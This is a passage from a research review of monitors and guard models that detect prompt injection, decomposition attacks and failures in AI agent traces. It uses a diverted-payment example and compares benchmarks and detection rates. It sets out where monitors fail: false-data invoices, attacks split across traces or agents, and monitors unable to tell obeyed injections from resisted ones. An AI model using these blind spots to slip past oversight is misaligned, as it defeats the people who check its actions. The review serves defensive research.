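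The two studies are only partly comparable. They used different training benchmarks and labelled the AgentDojo runs differently. Lin and colleagues relabelled them by whether an action would cause harm, whereas Abbasi and colleagues used AgentDojo's own test of whether the attacker had succeeded. DreamGuard also reads tool results, so it may react partly to the attack text. Lin and colleagues chose which layer of the language model to use partly for its "stable external transfer", so the other benchmarks were not entirely unseen during design.

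The design of the detector seems to matter as well as the training data. Lin and colleagues trained another monitor, TRACES, on the same SafetyDrift data. It caught 96.3% of bad runs on SafetyDrift, but on Agent Security Bench it flagged only 16.2% of bad runs and 21.8% of good ones, which is worse than chance. Training DreamGuard on AgentDrift, or the five simpler detectors on SafetyDrift, would help separate the effects of design and training data.

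In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to read a whole trace, decide whether it is abnormal, and identify the first step that went wrong. They trained it on mathematics, reasoning, coding and web tasks, then tested it on embodied AI tasks, in which an agent acts in a physical or simulated setting.

| Training | Detection (macro-F1) | Finding the wrong step |
|---|---|---|
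| None | 70.9% | 11.5% |
| Four other domains | 83.1% | 38.3% |
| All five domains | 83.8% | 52.5% |

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for normal and abnormal runs. Detection was barely worse on the new domain, but locating the exact error was considerably worse. However, Liu and colleagues held out only this one domain, and they tested failures, not attacks. They also made the abnormal runs in every domain the same way, by inserting an error into a good run and having a language model continue from there. The test therefore resembles the held-out domains of AgentDrift, where detectors that read text also did well, and is weak evidence of whether a detector would work on another benchmark.

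Changing the agent's language model may hurt a supervised detector less than changing the benchmark. *AgentShield* (2026) describes a classifier that uses 30 behavioural features, such as whether the agent gathered data before it changed anything. Trained on runs by GPT models, it had an F1 of 0.990 on runs by Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, with no false positives. However, the labels came from decoy tools that no honest task requires, and the evaluation covers only attacks in which the agent called a decoy, which excludes any attack that used only the ordinary payment tool.

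Training on more varied data might also help. Fomin trained prompt classifiers on many datasets at once, and they stayed well above chance on datasets left out of training. They were still less accurate on those datasets, and standard remedies such as adversarial training and reweighting did not recover the lost accuracy. Neither Zavrak, Abbasi and colleagues, nor Lin and colleagues trained a detector on agent traces from several benchmarks and tested it on one that was left out.

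## Can one prompted language model recognise different threats?

A prompted monitor is a general language model instructed to judge a trace. It is not trained on labelled attacks, so it has less opportunity than the detectors trained on AgentDrift to learn one benchmark's wording. It also has general knowledge, such as why a sudden change of bank account is suspicious. But its instructions can determine which threats it detects. In the broadest test so far, a monitor instructed to judge the whole conversation detected decomposition attacks well but was close to chance on prompt injection. The same model did well on both when instructed to judge the agent's latest action.

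### From a prompt to a score

The monitor's software sends the language model a prompt containing instructions and some or all of the trace. Pramod and colleagues instruct the model to write two or three sentences of reasoning and then give a rating from 1 (harmless) to 10 (clearly malicious). For most models, they average five ratings per message. A trace's score is the highest average among its messages.

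Their three main monitors differ in what they read and what they rate:

- The single-message monitor reads only the agent's latest message and rates the action in it.
- The content-judging monitor reads the whole conversation so far, after every message from anyone, and rates how malicious the tasks are taken together.
- The action-judging monitor reads the same conversation, but only after the agent's own messages. It rates the agent's current action and uses what the user and the tools wrote only as context.

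Suppose the bookkeeper's agent reads the email telling it to pay £4,800 to a new account. The content-judging monitor may give a high rating as soon as the email arrives. The action-judging monitor waits until the agent acts, and can then compare the payment with the bookkeeper's request. If the agent pays the £4,800, both monitors should raise an alarm. If the agent ignores the extra line and pays the correct £480, the content-judging monitor may still give just as high a rating, because the email remains in the conversation.

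The dishonest clerk's decomposition attack has no malicious email. A monitor that reads only the final payment call has little to go on, but the other two can connect it with the earlier change of account number. Their highest ratings might look like this:

| Run | Content-judging | Action-judging |
|---|---|---|
| Agent obeys the false email | 9 | 9 |
| Agent ignores the false email | 9 | 1 |
| Agent completes the clerk's three requests | 8 | 8 |
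| Agent completes three ordinary requests | 1 | 1 |

With these ratings, the content-judging monitor separates the clerk's run from ordinary work but can't tell whether the agent obeyed the email.

Software faults can also ruin a monitor's scores without any visible error. Pramod and colleagues found that, with its "thinking" mode on, Qwen3.6 27B used its whole output allowance on reasoning and never gave a rating. Their software recorded each missing rating as the lowest possible score, and one monitor's AUROC was 0.500, compared with 0.967 with thinking off. They recommend checking how many different scores a monitor produces, because a sudden drop in that number reveals the fault even without labelled runs.

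### How the Oxford benchmark was made

Pramod and colleagues at the University of Oxford built about 6,200 traces in one format. For the decomposition attacks, they started with 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks from DecomposedHarm, an existing dataset that splits each task into a series of requests. The harmful tasks have three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven. DecomposedHarm contains only the user's side of the conversation, so a language model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, wrote the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results without running any tools. The researchers also made a harder version of each attack by inserting unrelated harmless requests between the harmful ones.

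For prompt injection, they took recorded AgentDojo runs covering 947 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. They cut each run off soon after the agent received the attack text, and Gemma wrote up to three continuations of each. In 938 of the resulting traces, the agent carries out the attacker's task and then the user's. In 943, it carries out the attacker's task and abandons the user's. In the other 947, which are the good runs, it refuses the attacker's task and completes the user's.

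Gemma knew the hidden goal of each decomposition attack while writing it, so it might have left clues that a real trace would not contain. To check, the researchers had it rewrite 50 attacks without knowing the goal. The content-judging monitor's AUROC after eight messages fell only from 0.885 to 0.881. This makes such clues less likely, but a single model still wrote most of the material, and its habits could help a monitor in other ways.

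### One change in the instructions

Pramod and colleagues tested 14 configurations with prompted monitors and three with trained guard models. The table shows results with Gemma as the monitor. Recall is the highest each monitor could reach while flagging at most 10% of good runs.

| Monitor | AUROC, decomposition | AUROC, injection | Recall, decomposition | Recall, injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
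| Single-message | 0.904 | 0.921 | 78% | 82% |
| Content-judging | 0.960 | 0.521 | 96% | Limit not reachable |
| Action-judging | 0.952 | 0.985 | 94% | 99.7% |
| Extract-and-evaluate | 0.953 | 0.990 | 93% | 99.5% |

The extract-and-evaluate monitor calls the model twice. The first call picks out quotations from the trace that bear on whether the agent is behaving suspiciously. The second rates the agent using only those quotations and the user's first message. This monitor did about as well as the action-judging monitor on both threats.

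The content-judging monitor gave the maximum score to 63% of the good injection runs, so any threshold that raised alarms would flag at least that many. Its result of 0.521 shows that it can't distinguish runs in which the agent obeyed the injection from runs in which it didn't. This doesn't mean that the monitor misses injections, because the good runs also contain the attack text. The same monitor might do very well in a test where the good runs contained no attack text, but it would then be detecting attempted attacks, whether or not the agent obeyed them.

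The improvement from 0.521 to 0.985 comes partly from a change in which messages the monitor scores. The content-judging monitor also scores the user's messages and the tool results, so the malicious tool result can set the score for the whole trace before the agent has done anything. The action-judging monitor never scores that tool result. Pramod and colleagues changed the instruction and the set of scored messages together, and they say that the comparison isolates the effect of the instruction only approximately.

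The pattern held on other monitor models. The researchers ran the action-judging monitor on ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5. For injection, they also ran the content-judging monitor on nine of them.

| Range of AUROC across models | Decomposition | Injection |
|---|---|---|
| Content-judging | 0.941–0.968 | 0.504–0.711 |
| Action-judging | 0.901–0.966 | 0.814–0.992 |

Judging the action helped least on the smallest model, Qwen3.5 2B, where it raised the AUROC on injection only from 0.711 to 0.814. The single-message monitor did better on that model, at 0.848. A very small model may have trouble following the more complicated instruction or using a long conversation. Changing the monitor model is a useful check, but the traces stayed the same, so it can't rule out that the results depend on peculiarities in how Gemma wrote them.

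Longer reasoning made much less difference than the choice of what to judge. Pramod and colleagues compared four prompts with versions that asked for step-by-step reasoning. On decomposition attacks, asking for reasoning raised Gemma's AUROC by 0.013 to 0.036 and lowered Qwen3.6's by 0.004 to 0.024. It also made the models write 38 to 113 times as much text.

The injection test may be easier than real use because its agents tend to announce what they are about to do, whereas a hijacked agent in practice may make the tool call without comment. To label where the harm begins, the researchers checked that the agent's first step towards the attacker's goal named the target, such as an account or recipient, or stated that the agent was following the embedded instruction. They had Gemma rewrite 426 traces that failed this check.

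### Prompts written for one threat

A prompted monitor can be specific to one threat even without training. Nine of the 14 prompts in the Oxford test came from earlier work on decomposition attacks. They include the user's messages and the tool results, but not the agent's replies, and instruct the model to judge whether the tasks are malicious. Some also include worked examples of harmful goals split into smaller questions. With Gemma, these prompts had AUROCs of 0.839 to 0.960 on decomposition and 0.499 to 0.585 on injection.

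Pramod and colleagues then rewrote the simplest of the nine to include the agent's messages and judge its latest action. On injection, its AUROC rose from 0.511 to 0.852 with Gemma and from 0.617 to 0.987 with Qwen3.6. On decomposition, the threat the original prompt was written for, its AUROC with Gemma fell from 0.945 to 0.911.

*ORBIT* (September 2026) uses more specific prompts, giving its single-message monitor blocking criteria written for each attack. Someone must therefore know the attack before writing the prompt, and good results with such criteria would not show that the monitor could recognise an attack nobody had described to it.

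### When the agent refuses

A monitor that judges what the agent does should not flag a run in which the agent refuses to do harm. To test this, Pramod and colleagues copied 548 decomposition attacks up to the first harmful step and replaced that step with a refusal. They counted the edited runs as good, because the agent never acts harmfully, and used thresholds that flagged at most 10% of ordinary good runs.

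Monitors that judged the agent's action still flagged 28% to 48% of the refused runs on most models. The monitor that judged content flagged 82% to 99% on nine of the ten models. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the exception. It had a very strict threshold and also missed many real attacks.

The two kinds of monitor made these errors for different reasons. The action-judging monitors nearly always rated the refusal close to 1, but they had raised alarms at earlier steps that the researchers did not count as harmful. In a sample of similar early alarms, most were for preparation such as drafting a phishing email. The content-judging monitor usually rated the refusal between 8 and 9.3. It was told to rate how malicious the requests were, and an agent that declines because they look like fraud has in effect confirmed that they are malicious.

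Whether these alarms are false depends on what the operator wants. The user in every one of these runs was pursuing a harmful goal, and a firm would probably want to know that its clerk had tried to divert a payment, even if the agent refused. But it would be less happy with a monitor that kept stopping an agent that was already behaving properly.

The boundary between preparation and harm is also uncertain. A language model, Claude Opus 5, chose the first harmful step in each trace. When a different model labelled 40 of the traces, it chose the same message in 27. The refused runs use an older set of labels, and after relabelling, the first harmful step stayed in the same place in only 212 of the 548 attacks. The finding that the monitors react to more than harmful acts seems sound, but the exact rates depend on which step is labelled as the first harmful one.

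### AlignmentCheck on recorded runs

AlignmentCheck provides evidence from agents that actually ran. It is an experimental part of LlamaFirewall, an open-source security toolkit from Meta (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, *LlamaFirewall*, 2025). It prompts a language model with instructions and a few examples to compare the agent's actions with the user's stated goal. If a user asks for a beach holiday and the agent starts summarising the user's chat history for an unknown website, AlignmentCheck should flag the change of purpose.

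Chennabasappa and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck on 600 simulated scenarios, half of which contained attacks using seven injection techniques. With two large Llama models, it caught over 80% of the attacks with a false-positive rate below 4%. They also replayed recorded AgentDojo runs and counted an attack as prevented if AlignmentCheck flagged the run. The attack success rate fell from 17.6% to 2.9%. The share of user tasks completed also fell, from 47.7% to 43.1%, so AlignmentCheck would have stopped about one in ten of the runs that had completed the user's task.

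Abbasi and colleagues tested the released prompt separately with two language models, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and fixed their analysis plan before querying either one. At each step, the model received the user's request and the agent's tool calls so far, with their arguments, and judged whether the latest action pursued a goal that the user had not set. It did not see the tool results, which contained the attack text, or the agent's reasoning. Withholding both removed the announcements that may have made the Oxford test easier.

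Abbasi and colleagues calculated the trace score differently for each model. For Llama, they used the highest probability in the run that the model assigned to answering "true", meaning that the action was misaligned. For Claude, they counted the flagged steps. They also tested AlignmentCheck's own rule, which flags a run if the model flags any step in it.

| | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
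|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: AUROC | 0.930 | 0.934 |
| AgentDojo: hijacked runs flagged | 90% | 88% |
| AgentDojo: good runs flagged | 17% | 4% |
| AgentDrift: AUROC | 0.856 | 0.817 |
| AgentDrift: attacked runs flagged | 85% | 87% |
| AgentDrift: good runs flagged | 22% | 31% |

AlignmentCheck had no training on either benchmark, yet it ranked AgentDojo runs far better than any of the five detectors trained on AgentDrift, which were all close to chance. The good AgentDojo runs in this comparison contained no attacks. When Abbasi and colleagues also counted runs with unsuccessful attacks as good, the AUROC fell only slightly, to 0.916 with Llama and 0.918 with Claude. AlignmentCheck could therefore usually distinguish a hijacked agent from one that had resisted an attack, which the content-judging monitor in the Oxford test could not do.

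Despite this good ranking, the false-positive rate varied widely. With Claude, AlignmentCheck's rule flagged 4% of good runs on AgentDojo and 31% on AgentDrift, though AgentDrift deliberately includes harmless runs that look suspicious. When attacks are rare, rates like these can make most alarms false. Claude also refused to answer 174 times on AgentDojo, and the software counted each refusal as a flag, which is AlignmentCheck's default for answers it can't parse. Without those refusals, the false-positive rate on AgentDojo would have been 2.8% instead of 3.8%.

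A prompted monitor can use the name of an unfamiliar tool, but only if the name is meaningful. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names in AgentDrift, the AUROC with Llama fell from 0.856 to 0.765. They did not repeat this test on AgentDojo. A payment tool called "pay_invoice" helps the monitor more than one called "process_17", even if both do the same thing.

Meta had evaluated the AlignmentCheck prompt on AgentDojo before releasing it and may have refined it with those tasks in mind, so the AgentDojo result may also overstate how well the prompt works on a new benchmark. A Llama 3.3 70B model wrote AgentDrift's traces, which may have made them easier for the Llama version to judge. A benchmark that neither Meta nor the monitor's language model had encountered would be a fairer test.

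AlignmentCheck should be fairly easy to move between frameworks, because the tested version needs only the user's request and the agent's tool calls. However, Abbasi and colleagues did not test whether it is equally accurate when the same tasks run in different frameworks.

### Is the agent's action the right thing to judge?

Pramod and colleagues argue that one monitor can handle threats from any source by watching the agent's actions. A malicious email or request does harm only when the agent acts on it, so the monitor doesn't need to know whether the danger came from the user, a website or a tool. It could therefore also cover threats that nobody has thought of yet. Researchers in AI control also judge the agent's actions, because they treat the agent itself as a possible adversary and have no outside attacker to watch.

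The results support this argument for two types of attack, but two monitors that both judge actions can still cover different threats, because they may differ in what they count as a bad action. AlignmentCheck looks for actions that the user did not ask for. The clerk asked for every action in his run, so AlignmentCheck would be unlikely to raise an alarm. Neither Chennabasappa and colleagues nor Abbasi and colleagues report a test on decomposition attacks. The Oxford monitor is prompted to look for malice, which applies to both the clerk and the false email.

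A monitor also needs enough context to judge an action. In the setup Abbasi and colleagues tested, AlignmentCheck would receive the bookkeeper's request to pay an invoice and the agent's payment of £4,800, but not the email that supplied the sum. The payment would therefore look like what the bookkeeper wanted. AgentDojo's attacks are often easier to recognise because the attacker's task is unrelated to the user's.

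Giving the monitor the email would help if the email contained an obvious instruction to the agent, but an attacker could instead send an ordinary-looking invoice with a false account number. Pramod and colleagues distinguish attacks that give the agent a different task from attacks that feed it false data for the right task, and their benchmark contains only the first type. With false data, the agent's action can match the request and everything in the trace, so the monitor would need an outside record, such as the supplier's known bank details, to find the problem.

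Harm spread over many steps is a further difficulty. Reading the history helped in the Oxford test, where the content-judging monitor beat the single-message monitor on decomposition attacks with all nine models that ran both. But the single-message monitor still caught 78% of these attacks with Gemma, probably because the agent does something plainly harmful in many of the traces, such as sending a phishing email or logging in with stolen passwords. An attack like the clerk's, in which each step is routine office work, would probably be harder to detect than the average suggests.

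The attacker could also spread the steps over several traces. The clerk might make his three requests on different days, or a coordinating agent might give each part of a harmful task to a different agent. Pramod and colleagues point out that a monitor that reads each agent's trace separately would see only part of the attack, just like one that reads a single message. They suggest watching the coordinator, whose trace contains all the requests, but their benchmark does not test this. None of these tests establishes that prompted monitors are robust to adversaries who adapt to them.

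Failures raise a different problem, because they may involve no harmful action. The bookkeeper's failing run contained no malice and every call served the user's request, so a monitor looking for malice or for actions outside the request would find neither. An operator could add an instruction to check the agent's claims against the tool results, which might expose the false report of payment. But these tests cover only attacks, so they don't show whether a monitor with one prompt could detect both failures and attacks, or whether the extra instruction would make it worse at detecting attacks.

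## Can one guard model judge every kind of trace?

A guard model is a language model trained to classify text or traces as safe or unsafe. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes it as an auxiliary model that assesses another model's inputs or outputs without changing that model. A guard learns what counts as harmful mainly from labelled examples, whereas a prompted monitor relies mainly on its instructions. A guard can therefore be small and need little compute, but it may fail on material unlike its training examples. In published comparisons, guards built for single prompts and answers missed most unsafe agent traces. Guards trained on traces did much better, but they lost accuracy when the task changed, for example from spotting unsafe behaviour to checking compliance with a written policy.

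### Why a guard for chat may fail on a trace

To make a guard, engineers usually start with an ordinary language model and a set of labelled texts. For each text *xᵢ*, the model gives a probability to the correct label *yᵢ*, and training reduces the loss

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*).

Giving the correct label a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.11 to the loss, while giving it 0.1 adds 2.3, so confident mistakes raise the loss most. Meta and Alibaba trained their widely used guards, Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, mostly on prompts and answers, which differ from traces in three ways.

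Traces differ in format, and some guard models can't process every format. Pramod and colleagues found that Llama Guard 4 returns an error unless user and assistant turns alternate, and that Qwen3Guard silently drops tool messages. Unless someone reformats the trace, the email that redirects the bookkeeper's agent would never reach Qwen3Guard.

Each of these guards also works from a list of harms. Neither list includes obeying an injected instruction, and a payment of £4,800 is not harmful content in itself.

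Finally, the harm may come before the last message. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of a model that is asked how to hide mace from airport security, describes ways to do so in its reasoning, and then refuses to answer. A guard that reads only the prompt and the final response would miss the unsafe reasoning. In an agent's run, the unsafe part may be a tool call that has already taken effect.

Pramod and colleagues tested both guards on their Oxford benchmark. They rewrote each trace as alternating user and agent turns, put tool results in the user turns, and had each guard score the conversation after every agent message. Recall is again the highest achievable while flagging at most 10% of good runs. The last row shows results for their prompted monitor that reads only the agent's latest message.

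| | AUROC, decomposition | Recall, decomposition | AUROC, injection | Recall, injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, built-in categories | 0.913 | 83.4% | 0.803 | 49.1% |
| Llama Guard 4, benchmark's policies | 0.928 | 89.5% | 0.802 | 52.0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.897 | 69.3% | 0.634 | 24.2% |
| Prompted Gemma 4, single message | 0.909 | 80.7% | 0.921 | 81.5% |

Llama Guard 4 did about as well as the prompted monitor on decomposition attacks, many of which contain plainly harmful steps. Both guards did much worse on injection, most likely because they recognise harmful material but don't reliably compare the agent's action with what the user asked for. The layout of the trace doesn't seem to be the cause, because giving every message its own turn lowered the AUROC on injection by less than 0.02. Replacing Llama Guard's categories with the benchmark's policy list didn't help on injection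 either.

### A guard trained on traces

*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a guard trained on whole traces. The guard checks whether any step was unsafe, and a separately trained version labels the risk's source, the agent's failure mode, and the resulting harm. For the injected payment, the source is an instruction in something the agent read, the failure mode is an unconfirmed action, and the harm is financial. Many earlier lists of risks treated prompt injection and unauthorised access as alternatives, although prompt injection is a cause and unauthorised access is a result.

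The training data used the same three parts. For each trace, software drew one of 8 sources, one of 14 failure modes and one of 10 harms, set whether the agent would resist, and selected tools from a library of about 10,000. Language models then wrote the user's request, the agent's messages and the tool results. The dataset contains over 100,000 traces, and automatic checks rejected about half of those generated.

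The Shanghai researchers compared their guard with general models and existing guards on three benchmarks of agent traces. Two of them, R-Judge and ASSE-Safety, come from other groups, but ATBench comes from the same pipeline as the guard's training data.

| F1 | R-Judge | ASSE-Safety | ATBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.3% | 74.2% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.8% | 78.2% | 90.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, before guard training | 67.6% | 48.1% | 57.9% |
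| Llama Guard 4 12B | 63.2% | 41.2% | 28.2% |
| ShieldAgent | 84.6% | 82.9% | 70.9% |
| AgentDoG 4B | 92.7% | 81.2% | 93.0% |

Large general models mostly outperformed existing guards on the three benchmarks. The researchers conclude that general models significantly outperform existing guards on all three, but ShieldAgent, an existing guard for agents, beat every general model on ASSE-Safety, and small general models did poorly. Llama 3.1 8B caught every unsafe trace on R-Judge, but its precision was only 53% because it flagged nearly everything. Its F1 was still 69.5%, higher than Llama Guard 4's.

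Llama Guard 4 had the opposite problem on ATBench, where it raised no false alarms but caught only 16.4% of the unsafe traces. In the Oxford test, where the researchers chose a threshold that allowed some false alarms, it caught 83% of the decomposition attacks. The benchmarks contain different harms, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but some of the poor recall on ATBench may come from an overly strict decision rule.

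Training on traces raised the F1 of the 4B model (about four billion parameters) from 67.6% to 92.7% on R-Judge, slightly above GPT-5.2 and below Gemini 3 Flash. On ATBench, the 4B model's recall and precision imply that it flagged about 25 of 250 safe traces, a false-positive rate of 10%.

Diagnosis was much less accurate than detection. The table shows how often each model chose the correct label for an unsafe ATBench trace.

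| Accuracy | Source | Failure mode | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.6% | 20.4% | 30.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38.0% | 22.4% | 34.8% |
| AgentDoG 4B | 82.0% | 32.4% | 58.4% |

The failure mode was the hardest part for all three, perhaps because its categories overlap. The £4,800 payment could be an "unconfirmed action" or "improper tool use", which includes trusting a tool's result without checking it. AgentDoG led partly because it was trained on these particular categories, while the general models had only the definitions in their prompt.

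### Failures and attacks in the same test

In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 general models and seven guards on more than 1,000 traces. They started with real runs by five models on an existing set of tool-calling tasks and kept only those with no execution errors. For each type of risk, software looked for a step where the risk could plausibly occur, altered the trace to create it, and cut the trace off there, so the monitor had to judge an unsafe call before it ran. Fixed code made the edits, sometimes using a false value supplied by a language model, so the researchers knew exactly what was wrong and where.

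| Group | Types of risk |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Instructions in a tool's description; instructions in a tool's result |
| Privacy leaks | Personal details; access keys; internal data |
| Hallucination | Ambiguous argument; invented tool; invented value; unrequested argument; missing data type |
| Inconsistent tools | Outdated version; description that contradicts the tool's name or arguments |

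Unlike the Oxford benchmark, this one includes failures as well as attacks. General models consistently outperformed the guards. *AgentDoG* reported the same advantage on traces from a very different source. A model's architecture mattered more than its size. Accuracy improved later in the traces, which Chen and colleagues attribute to models giving less weight to the tool definitions and more to what the agent does.

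A guard model's skill with structured data, such as the format agents use for tool calls, was the best predictor of its accuracy on TraceSafe, with a correlation of 0.79. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, had almost no correlation with accuracy. A guard may therefore be good at recognising harmful requests and still misread a tool call.

But the choice of risks probably contributes to this result. Seven of the twelve types, those in the last two groups, involve mismatches or defects in tool calls and definitions, which are largely structural. Skill with structured data would help less in detecting the injected payment, because its tool name, sum and account number are all valid. The correlation also comes from at most 20 models, and it doesn't show that training a guard on structured data would make it better at detecting attacks.

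### One case in several forms

Guards built for one task tend to fail on others. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tried to train one guard that works across formats. They took 1,000 safe and unsafe cases from public datasets of prompts and answers, and had a language model rewrite each case as a conversation, a single-agent trace and a multi-agent trace. For example, a user's wish to leak protected data could appear as a direct request, a tool call or a message between agents.

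They then trained a very small guard, Qwen3Guard 0.6B, to reduce the sum of three losses. The classification loss is the one described above. The contrastive loss works on the vector that the model computes for each version of a case. For version *i* it is

*Lᵢ* = −(1/|*Pᵢ*|) Σₚ log [ exp(*zᵢ* · *zₚ* / *τ*) / Σₐ exp(*zᵢ* · *zₐ* / *τ*) ],

where *Pᵢ* contains the other versions of the same case with the same label, *p* runs over *Pᵢ*, and *a* runs over all the versions used for comparison. The vector for version *i* is *zᵢ*, and *τ* controls how strongly differences in similarity count. The loss falls when versions of one case have similar vectors and other cases have different ones, so the guard learns to disregard the format.

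The calibration loss compares the guard's confidence on one version of a case with its reliability on the others. Suppose the guard correctly labels a prompt unsafe with 95% confidence, but gives "unsafe" a probability of only 50% when the same case appears as a conversation and 70% when it appears as a trace. The average for those two versions is 60%, so the loss penalises the 95% as overconfident. It penalises underconfidence less, because an operator can refer an uncertain case to a person.

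Confidence matters when software uses it to decide whether to block an action, allow it or ask someone. Expected calibration error measures how far confidence differs from accuracy. The tester sorts judgements into groups with similar confidence and calculates

*ECE* = Σ (*n_b* / *N*) |*acc_b* − *conf_b*|,

where *N* is the number of judgements, and *n_b*, *acc_b* and *conf_b* are the size, accuracy and average confidence of group *b*. Suppose a guard makes 60 judgements with 95% confidence and gets 70% of them right, then makes 40 with 65% confidence and gets 65% right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 0 = 15 percentage points.

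Pham and colleagues tested the resulting model, UniGuard, on ATBench and on two benchmarks that supply a written policy with each case, PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench. They call all three unseen interfaces, but UniGuard had already trained on agent traces, so ATBench tests a new way of recording traces, not an entirely new kind of input.

| F1 | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
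| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, before training | 9.8% | 4.3% | 56.7% |
| AgentDoG 4B | 71.1% | 60.6% | 65.9% |
| PolicyGuard 4B | 7.1% | 87.6% | 72.0% |
| UniGuard 0.6B | 66.4% | 64.8% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5% | 81.8% | 76.9% |

The two specialised guards did worse outside their own tasks. AgentDoG had the best score on ATBench but was weaker on written policies. PolicyGuard, which was trained to detect violations of stated policies, had the best score on PolicyGuardBench but missed almost every unsafe trace on ATBench. Their confidence was also unreliable away from those tasks, with calibration errors of 45 to 46 points for AgentDoG on the two policy benchmarks and 45 points for PolicyGuard on ATBench.

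UniGuard's performance was more even. Its F1 was on average 45.12 points higher than its base model's, and its calibration error fell by an average of 35.41 points, to about 8. The new training did little harm to its ability to judge ordinary prompts and answers, where its F1 fell by an average of only 0.35 points across eight tests.

Most of the gain came from the new data. Training on the same cases with only the classification loss raised average F1 by about 32 points over the starting model, and the other two losses together added about 13 more. Removing only the calibration loss barely changed F1 but raised the calibration error by 18 to 28 points.

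UniGuard's F1 on ATBench is 66.4%, the same score a monitor would get by flagging every trace, since just under half of the full benchmark's traces are unsafe. The match may be a coincidence, but the main results don't include the recall or false-positive rate needed to check. The starting model flagged very few unsafe traces, so it could have gained more than 50 F1 points just by flagging more traces. Low calibration error wouldn't rule out indiscriminate flagging either, because a guard that called every trace unsafe with 50% confidence would be right about half the time, and so almost perfectly calibrated on ATBench.

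A guard can also specialise in judging whole traces or single steps, and one that blocks actions has to be good at judging single steps. According to *StepGuard* (2026), AgentDoG's training raised its average F1 on whole traces but lowered it on single steps. StepGuard, a 4B guard trained to judge steps, scored 83.3% on whole traces and 84.1% on single steps.

### How much depends on synthetic traces

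AgentDoG and UniGuard both learned from traces that language models wrote, and ATBench consists of such traces too. The Shanghai researchers kept the tools in AgentDoG's training data out of ATBench, so AgentDoG's 93.0% shows it can handle unfamiliar tools. But the same method produced both the benchmark and the training data, and *BraveGuard* (2026) points out that ATBench's traces follow the format and diagnostic structure that AgentDoG learned from.

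The method could also reveal the correct label to the guard. The pipeline plans each safe trace so that the agent notices a threat and defends against it, so a guard may learn to look for an agent that announces a defence. The pipeline then adds a summary to each trace that describes how the attack succeeded or how the agent stopped it. If the guard's input includes these summaries, part of its task is to understand a statement of the outcome. Real traces would have no such summary, and most safe runs would contain no attack. AgentDoG's false-positive rate on ordinary office work could therefore be quite different from 10%.

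AgentDoG's score on ATBench also differs between papers: it was 93.0% in the Shanghai comparison and 71.1% in the one by Pham and colleagues. GPT-5.2's score differed by a similar amount, 90.7% against 66.5%, so the cause is probably not specific to AgentDoG. The Shanghai comparison used a 500-trace version of ATBench, and the instructions to the models may have differed. GPT-5.2 was one of four models that helped label that version, which may have raised its score there.

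R-Judge is better evidence for AgentDoG because other researchers made it. *BraveGuard* tests guards on traces of OpenClaw, an agent that operates a computer. With GPT-5.5 running the agent, existing guards averaged 38.8% accuracy, while guards trained on OpenClaw traces reached 82.4%. The benefit of training on traces is therefore probably not just an artefact of the Shanghai pipeline. But all of BraveGuard's training traces came from OpenClaw, so its guards may have learned how that agent behaves as well as what makes a run unsafe.

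The evidence for UniGuard is weaker. It comes from a single preprint from October 2026 that nobody has yet replicated, and the model's training traces are imitations of agent runs based on 1,000 chat cases. Pham and colleagues do not claim that UniGuard will work with new kinds of harm, tools or policies. They suggest expanding its training data with real traces, more policies and more agent frameworks.

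## Are the alarms early enough and precise enough to act on?

An operator acts on individual alarms, so enough of them must be true, and they must come early enough to prevent the attack or failure. If 2% of runs contain a successful attack, AlignmentCheck's best result so far implies about two false alarms for every true one, and its other results are much worse. A monitor that judges the agent's actions usually catches prompt injection in time, but it often reacts to a decomposition attack before the agent has done anything harmful. Failures can end a run before a monitor has enough evidence to raise an alarm.

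### When attacks are rare, most alarms are false

Write *π* for prevalence, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate. Out of all runs, the monitor correctly flags a share *πr* and wrongly flags a share (1 − *π*)*f*, so

precision = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

Abbasi and colleagues used this formula to calculate how their detectors would perform if attacks were rare. Their combined detector, which uses tool counts and general behaviour, has an AUROC of 0.879 on AgentDrift when all the tools are familiar. They set its threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. On the test data, it caught 77.1% of attacks and flagged 19.2% of good runs. The table shows what these rates imply for 10,000 runs if 2% are hijacked.

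| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked runs | 154 | 46 | 200 |
| Good runs | 1,882 | 7,918 | 9,800 |
| Total | 2,036 | 7,964 | 10,000 |

The precision is 154 / 2,036, or 0.076, which means about 12 false alarms for every attack caught. Good runs outnumber hijacked ones by 49 to 1, so a modest error rate on good runs produces far more alarms than the attacks do, even though the monitor catches 77% of them. Inferring from this high recall that an alarm is probably an attack is the base-rate fallacy, which Axelsson described for intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000).

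To find the false-positive rate that would make half the alarms true, set the two terms in the denominator equal:

*f* = *πr* / (1 − *π*) = 0.02 × 0.771 / 0.98 ≈ 1.6%.

The detector's actual rate is twelve times as high. With attacks in 2% of runs, even a monitor that caught every attack but also flagged 10% of good runs would have a precision of only 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.098) ≈ 0.17.

A much lower false-positive rate may be out of reach. Pramod and colleagues tested their three main monitors with Gemma on two threats. In five of the six combinations of monitor and threat, no threshold kept the false-positive rate to 2%, because too many good runs got the top score. This matters in practice because AI control researchers have assumed that reviewers can examine only about 2% of runs.

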